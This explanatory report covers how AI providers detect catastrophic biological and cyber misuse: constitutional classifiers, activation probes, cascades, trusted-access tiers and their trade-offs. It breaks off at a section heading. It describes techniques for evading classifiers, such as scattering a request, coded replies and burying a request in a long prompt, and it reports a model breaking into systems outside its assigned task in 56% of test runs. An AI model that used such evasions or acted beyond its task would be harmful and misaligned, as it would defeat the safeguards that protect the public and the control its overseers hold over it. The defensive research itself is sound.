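# Detecting catastrophic misuse of AI models: red-teaming and monitoring tools for providers

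## What misuse detection is and what a provider can see

Misuse detection means finding people who use an AI model to do harm, early enough to stop them. Most of this work falls to the model's provider, the company that runs the model on its own or rented servers and sells or gives access to it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. Customers send requests to those servers and get replies back, but never hold a copy of the model. The provider can therefore examine both requests and replies, and can refuse, slow down or end the service. When anyone can download a model, nobody can monitor and control its use in this way.

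Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using a model to cause mass death or very large damage, mainly through biological, chemical or cyber attacks. There is no agreed threshold for "very large". *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a California State Assembly analysis of the bill adds that the damage must come from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which matches dangerous capabilities to protections, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An attack that seriously injured 500 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

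Some terrible cases fall below both thresholds. Canadian police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI's scanning systems had flagged the suspect's account about eight months earlier, and the company had banned it without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

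Everyday abuse such as spam and fraud is a different problem from catastrophic misuse. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating personas, which conversed with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A filter that misses a tenth of such messages still removes most of the harm. With a weapon, a single missed case may account for all of the harm, and there are few real examples to learn from.

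A model can also do damage without a malicious user, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats as a separate danger. In tests with decoy targets and its usual safeguards off, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into systems outside its assigned task in 56% of runs. Monitoring for that kind of failure checks whether the model stays within its instructions. Misuse detection has to determine what the person giving the instructions intends, which is no easier when the model follows them perfectly.

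### One request, followed through the service

The provider of a hosted model has evidence about a user before the first question, because signing up leaves an email address, usually a payment method, and the network address of the connection. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher working on bird flu who had a privacy-focused email account with an automatically generated username, and who connected through rented US servers from a region where the company offers no service. Many harmless people do one of these things, but the combination was harder to dismiss given the subject of the research.

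The provider next sees the request itself, which a classifier can check immediately. A classifier is a model trained to label a text or exchange, here as allowed or as possible misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running side by side during the conversation, each checking for one kind of harm.

While the main model works on its answer, it produces internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. A detector can look for signs of misuse in these activations instead of in the text. OpenAI added detectors of this type for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

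A vague question can draw a very specific answer, so the request may not show what help the person would get, but the reply does. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a system in which a filter blocks a reply that looks unsafe, the block triggers an automated review, and human reviewers join when needed.

Some misuse is visible only in a history of exchanges, which the provider has if it stores them. Anthropic describes a Russia-based buyer of military and civilian goods who made mundane requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence, and the company's human reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's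 behaviour over time. Monitoring that uses earlier exchanges and assesses them together is called stateful monitoring.

The remaining evidence comes from outside the service. Anthropic compares its records with industry reports and public code repositories, and its investigators follow social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Other companies and governments may pass on tips.

Large blind spots remain. A provider cannot see into a laboratory or into a customer's use of a rival's model, and it cannot later review exchanges it has agreed not to store. One group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline by the time Anthropic banned its accounts.

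### Right and wrong alarms

Every detector flags some harmless exchanges and misses some real misuse. Three measures describe how often this happens. Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are real misuse. The counts in this table are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

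| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. Even with rates this good, precision is only 90 out of 1,090, about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms concern an innocent customer. Precision is low because harmless exchanges outnumber misuse ten thousand to one. If only ten exchanges in the same traffic were real misuse, the same detector's precision would fall below 1%. Providers therefore normally investigate an alarm before concluding that misuse occurred.

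In practice the "10" in the table is also unknown, because nobody has a list of the cases the detector missed. Providers try to estimate it by red-teaming, which means authorising people to attack the safeguards (the measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse) to expose weaknesses that engineers can then fix. Much of that effort goes into finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

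### Why refusal is not enough

Providers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the training has improved. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be slightly better than even. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals. Still, a refusal does little to hinder a patient attacker if the provider leaves the account open and doesn't record the attempt.

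A harder problem is that much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial uses, and a model that refused all of it would be useless to medicine. One customer used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The account looked suspicious, however, because it was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers and shared network infrastructure with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

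Refusals can also give a provider leads to investigate. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange about a different grant application, on making a virus more transmissible. The company still investigated, partly because the work was to take place at a military institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the operator, who returned within days.

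Detection therefore aims to catch an actor while the help received or the number of victims is still small. The time available depends on the weapon. NTI's *Risky Business* recounts that OpenAI, after working with biology and security experts, concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with a model, so there should be many chances to notice. Cyber attacks can move much faster. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another affiliate broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A provider may only be able to stop attackers like these after they have hit their first victim but before they reach others.

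### From contingency plan to daily practice

In 2023, most published work on catastrophic risk from AI concerned tests that a company runs before releasing a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what should happen when those tests fall short. They argued that testers will miss some dangers and that a model can become more dangerous after release as people connect it to new tools. They took a four-stage process from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor and analyse, carry out the correction, then recover and learn from it. The five corrections they described were restricting particular users, limiting how often they can call on the model, removing a capability or feature, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

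The paper imagines a case in which a company raises its hourly limit on requests and users build autonomous agents that suddenly work well. Some of the agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company responds by restoring the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The response is carefully planned, but investigative journalists, rather than the company, discover the misuse. O'Brien and colleagues list obstacles to monitoring, including too much data, the trade-off between false alarms and misses, and skilled actors who evade it. They leave most of the solution to later work and limit their proposals to models whose developer still controls access.

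By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, all including some measures against misuse after release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The survey covers what companies promised and does not show that the measures work.

The stronger safeguards date from 2025. Anthropic switched on new precautions when it released Claude 4 that May, as Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported. In June OpenAI described detection systems that run at all times across its products, and rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* identifies as the first model it treated as "High" capability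 in biology, meaning that the model could give novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI deployed its first "High" model for cybersecurity in February 2026. That September it deployed GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) rates as its first model at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, able with the right tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

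### How serious the threat is

The best experiment on biology had a reassuring result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

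The comparison is weak because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without; at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models were still ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that having a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, and make a very large one unlikely for those models and those users.

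*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (November 2026), re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks. It found that much of the failure came before the bench work, at a step that needs only a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. A lack of manual skills that text cannot teach was therefore not the only possible reason the models helped so little. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with choosing the right DNA pieces for one task, but only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Nobody can know how many of the others would have failed at the bench anyway, but the trial now looks like poor grounds for confidence that current models would help as little.

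Two computer-based studies have similar findings, though neither shows that anyone could make a weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk.

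Anthropic is less sure of its newer models, and has launched some of them with stronger safeguards for that reason. Tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. In September 2026 the company wrote that it "cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. The trial studied beginners and Anthropic's statement is about experts, so the two do not conflict. Anthropic does not take the misuse it has found as a sign that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can do little to check these judgements, because Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and biological agents involved.

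Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the year from summer 2025, and some received step-by-step guides, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It is unknown how many of these people were serious and how many were only curious.

Cyber attacks using AI models have already caused harm. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a single government authority in North Africa. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic found no such cyber activity on its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which have stronger safeguards.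 Either the safeguards are keeping attackers away, or some attackers on those models have not been detected.

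## Deciding which activity should raise an alarm

A detector can only flag misuse that somebody has described in advance. "Help with biological weapons" is too vague a description, because a nursing student and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about how a virus spreads. Providers therefore work backwards from the event they fear, asking who would carry it out and what help that person would need from a model.

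### Naming the actor and the harm

Providers take the first step in their published safety policies, which define the dangers. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025 distinguished between a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and one that substantially helps the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, which has its own expert teams. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the first danger more bluntly as "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995. In this field, uplift means how much more an actor can do with the model than without it.

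The rule for raising an alarm depends largely on which actors the provider wants to stop. A novice needs an explanation of steps that specialists already know, so a rule aimed at novices can focus on known weapons and practical instructions. An expert team gains more from faster research or new designs, and its requests look like ordinary science. In 2025 Anthropic aimed its biological safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. The stronger safeguards on some newer models are also meant to hinder experts, and they restrict a wide range of dual-use research.

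A provider also has to work out where the model's help would make a difference. OpenAI's policy compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Comparing it with rival models can give a different answer, as it did in a June 2026 incident. Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model for general use, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones, so the bypass gave little uplift over those models. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless coding requests. By then the US government had learned of Amazon's findings and placed export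 controls on the model.

Not every danger needs a detection rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five functions:

- limiting what the model knows, for example by filtering its training data
- training the model to refuse
- detecting misuse and intervening
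- controlling who has access
- helping governments and others to build defences outside the model

The taxonomy also separates measures built into the model from those in the surrounding system and those in society at large. Combining them helps because they should fail independently, so one may catch a request that another misses.

For detection, the Forum suggests watching for patterns tied to dangerous pathogens or toxins and for the key steps in developing a weapon, and using stateful monitoring to catch users who gather such information systematically. Both methods are limited because people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and because it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading privacy or flagging legitimate research. The Forum does not say which combination of safeguards works best. In July 2025, it marked automated monitoring of requests and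 replies as part of every member's safety framework, but identity checks on users as still experimental or proposed.

### Three bands and a safety margin

The next step is to sort requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of the company's guidance to customers, separates "prohibited use" from "high risk dual use". Prohibited activities, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have almost no defensive purpose. Dual-use activities include exploiting a vulnerability, which attackers do to break in and defenders do to prove that a flaw needs fixing. Everything else is harmless. These categories apply in addition to the usage policy that customers agree to, which has listed forbidden ways of compromising computers and networks since September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025).

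Anthropic writes a more detailed document for its classifiers, called a constitution. It contains rules separating allowed content from restricted content, and Anthropic uses it to generate the classifiers' training data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting a patient's lab results as harmless, and virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use. When a user asks Fable 5 about any of these dual-use topics, the system passes the request to a less capable model.

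Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier's boundary within the range of harmless requests, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very probably innocent. This safety margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since one that moves the boundary slightly may unlock only harmless requests.

The margin can be very wide. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. In a small test of that version, seconds0 asked it 120 exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none in computer security. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is too few for precise rates, but blocking more questions in high-school biology than in virology clearly does not match the danger of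 the two subjects.

Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with advice from internal and external experts, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for recall, so users have to trust Anthropic that the classifier protects as well as before.

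### Ranking the people behind the requests

Rules about content determine which exchanges to block, but they are less useful for deciding which of several hundred offending accounts an investigator should look at first. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to answer that question for cyber attacks in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. From the accounts Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, they selected 832 with enough detail on record and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

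They then gave each actor an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or possible impact. ARiES adds these factors, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply theirs, on the reasoning that an attack fails if any ingredient is missing.

Suppose threat, the model's contribution and impact are each rated from 0 to 1. A criminal who uses the model to write working ransomware, but has no known victim, gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0. A beginner who defaces one small website gets 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying the ratings gives the criminal 0 and the beginner about 0.02, so the beginner comes first in the queue. Adding the ratings and dividing by three gives the criminal 0.57 and the beginner 0.27. Addition gives the more useful order because the aim is to find the ransomware author before there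 is a victim.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of calculating the score by addition. The score measures how concerning Anthropic judges a case to be, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Some traditional warning signs predicted the score poorly. Technical skill was one component of the score, so the researchers removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, meaning that skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of different techniques an actor used had a similar correlation, 0.27. The median actor used 16 techniques, which might have suggested a well-funded group five years earlier. It also made no difference whether people used the chat interface, a coding tool or a direct connection from their own software.

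The actors' activities were more informative. About two-thirds of the actors had used Claude to develop malware, but such preparatory work was roughly as common among the least dangerous actors as among the most dangerous. The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The 54 actors, out of 832, who used Claude for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Other hands-on work inside a victim's network, such as extracting stored passwords, was three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the group overall.

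Part of this link may come from the scoring itself, because an attacker who is already inside a network will tend to rate higher on impact. The data also cover only banned accounts, so they can help rank offenders but cannot be used to estimate how often an alarm for lateral movement would flag innocent people. Professional security testers, for example, move through networks as part of their job. Anthropic has nevertheless extended its classifiers and its detectors on internal activations to cover the techniques associated with high scores.

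That advantage may not last, because less skilled actors are taking up the same techniques. A list of techniques also fails to capture one kind of danger. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. The difference was that the group had connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and let it work as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step with little human involvement.

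ATT&CK has an entry for each of those steps, but none for an agent that links them, changes course when one fails, or continues without a person. Two attacks can therefore have identical ATT&CK entries even though one needed a skilled team at every stage and the other ran largely without human involvement. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE and developing signals for long autonomous sequences of actions. Providers will have to combine these signals with others, because harmless coding agents also work through long sequences without supervision.

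### When the rule lets dangerous work through

In biology, a provider can know what a user is doing and still not know whether to stop it. Anthropic described two such cases in September 2026. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules from several groups of animals, and then a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse, and the work was part of a state-supported programme. A second researcher used Claude to redesign a range of toxins for a national research programme, mostly for medical purposes. The researcher also told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports.

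The biological classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were experts working on new compounds that do not spread from person to person. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for getting around its regional restrictions, which is a violation whatever the subject of the work.

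A stricter rule would have stopped the toxin work, along with much medical research. Botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon, now treats migraines in tiny doses, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic chose the stricter rule for Fable 5, so the model is not yet usable for professional drug development.

Better classifiers would not remove the difficulty, because the text often lacks the information needed to judge a user's purpose. Sophisticated actors know that providers are watching and describe their work in terms of its benefits. Openly malicious requests tend to come from people with less skill. Even an honest answer about purpose may not help much. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their research was basic or defensive. If they had been able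 to use a chatbot, they could have described their intentions sincerely while building a weapon.

### Trusted access and its critics

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from everyone else, is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The provider can then keep the content rule strict for the public, and it examines the customer as well as the request.

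In cybersecurity these programmes are well established. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
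| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Some activities stay forbidden at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious intent. Members need separate approval before they use the access to serve customers, and they cannot yet offer products that let customers prompt the model directly.

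OpenAI began its equivalent in February 2026 alongside a new coding model (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April it had added tiers that give users stronger tools if they pass stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations. In May OpenAI started a limited preview of a specialised cyber model (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, because all three of Anthropic's tiers now include its current Mythos model and an independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier.

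Access programmes for biology have followed more slowly. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme for biologists that the company worked on with the US government, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* now directs them to a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and show that the research fits its institutional mission. OpenAI has a separate access process for GPT-Rosalind, its model line for advanced life-science research.

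The most immediate objection is about who is left out. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can enter Anthropic's middle tier only if its business registration is at least a year old, two of its testers hold certificates, and it can document recent work. OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, so it excludes scientists who work alone. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions with existing service agreements, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash among AI researchers when Fable 5 launched, because it rerouted questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

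The delay can be short for applicants who qualify. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked during security work and then approved for dual-use activities a few days after applying. But one account is little evidence of how often applicants fail, and high demand is pushing Anthropic's reviews for the middle tier past their two-week target.

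A second objection is that the companies make the decisions themselves. Both reserve the right to withdraw access at their "sole discretion". An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides again. At the top tier, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. This makes the decision less private, but it can also introduce criteria unrelated to a user's conduct. The export controls of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When the government relented, a set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

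Verification is also weakest in the cases that motivated it. The two toxin researchers were working scientists in state-backed programmes, and an employment check would have confirmed this without revealing the programmes' purpose. Vetting a customer also does not guarantee that the customer is the one using the model. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from one company and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic's cyber programme therefore requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days. It also requires most members to let Anthropic keep records of their exchanges, so that Anthropic can continue to check for misuse after admitting them.

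## Screening each exchange as it happens

Few users belong to trusted access programmes. For everyone else, the provider has to apply its rules automatically to every request while the model is still writing. Chat services display a reply a few words at a time, so a check that finishes after the last word comes too late to stop a dangerous answer. The check also has to use little compute, because the provider runs it on harmless exchanges too.

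### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how to build such a screen with few examples of real misuse to learn from. Anthropic starts with a constitution, a set of rules that permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many requests and replies involving both allowed and restricted content. To add variety, Anthropic translates these examples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.

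Engineers use the examples to train an input classifier, which reads the user's request, and an output classifier, which reads the model's reply as it appears. Anthropic also trains them on a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor, so they are less likely to flag ordinary questions. If someone discovers a new kind of attack, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

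In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded against the same model with them. Many of the attempts used techniques that Anthropic already knew, so a person inventing new ones could succeed more often. In a public contest, one team found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

The classifiers raised the share of harmless conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. That was 19 more refusals in a sample of only 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The rise in computing costs was more definite, at 23.7%, and nearly all of the added spending went on checking people who had done nothing wrong.

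### Reading the reply together with the request

Checking requests and replies separately also let attackers evade the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier checking only the reply.

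Such tricks also make the model's answers worse, which is a drawback for the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks is a bad sign for defenders, since somebody may find a third that reduces the model's ability even less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the request. It checks the request first, then checks again after each new batch of words in the reply. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as they had with separate classifiers. However, the new system needed 50% more computation than the old one because it used a larger model to check the replies.

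To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The first classifier can wrongly flag many exchanges because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. In this version, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with a newer second-stage model and other engineering improvements, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

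The first stage, in which the small classifier reads every exchange, accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses a third of a unit on every exchange, while the large one adds only a tenth of a unit on average. Further savings therefore had to come from a way to read every exchange with much less compute.

### Reading the model's internal activations

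A probe is a small, cheap classifier that reads the main model's internal activations instead of its text. The main model has to compute these activations anyway to produce its answer, so the probe adds very little work. The simplest version, a linear probe, calculates a score after each token (a word or part of a word):

z = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations for the latest token, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, and *b* is a constant. A standard formula converts the score *z* into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use two of Google's open models to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while using the smaller model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

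Training a probe for live use is harder than the formula suggests, because the training labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to score the exchange after every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later includes a question about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless in both.

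Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting errors on each token in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the token's score. A token scoring 3 therefore counts about 1,100 times as much as one scoring −4, and the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which matters because a single flag in live use can stop the whole reply. They also averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one stray high score would not trigger an alarm.

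On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, did only slightly better. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Two text classifiers of different sizes agreed with each other more, so combining them helped less. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same exchanges they tested it on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. However, a plain average worked almost as well.

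In the finished system, a probe checks all traffic. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls the Haiku classifier and decides using a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of the total. It used about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier on its own. Anthropic estimates that the extra computing is roughly 1% of what it takes to run a model like Claude Opus 4.

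| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues set up for their comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Both intermediate designs in the table refused less than the final one. The probe's main benefit is that checking everything now takes little compute.

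### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Google DeepMind has had more difficulty with probes for cyber attacks, where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to screen requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and left the model's replies to later work. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in its public Gemini services.

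Long prompts were one difficulty. A programmer may paste in a code library of nearly a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a harmful request in one. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these hidden attacks, because the few harmful tokens barely changed the average. One probe that used the highest scores instead caught every hidden attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, since a million tokens offer many chances for a falsely high score.

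As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the buried attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. They trained it only on short prompts; training on long ones took 22 times as much compute.

The same probe did worse on other tests. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the classifier, missed 21% of the disguised attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless questions, at more than 10,000 times the cost.

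Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade too. In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but needs the second classifier to judge one harmful. In the Google DeepMind design, the probe decides clear cases both ways and only uncertain ones go to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, this design had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide enough that the difference in error could be due to chance.

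A newer probe from the company Reflection AI keeps a running record of the conversation and updates it with each token. For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) labelled each part of a conversation separately so the probe could learn to distinguish a harmful request from the model's harmless refusal. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, and slowed the service by 0.6% with one extra graphics processor.

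Those results come with two qualifications. A language model supplied the labels, and passages it could not label firmly did not count, which removes many of the hardest cases. The researchers also let the alarm flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. These sessions were deliberately difficult, so the figure does not predict refusals in ordinary use, but it is a hundred times the rate Anthropic reported for its real traffic.

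### OpenAI's layers

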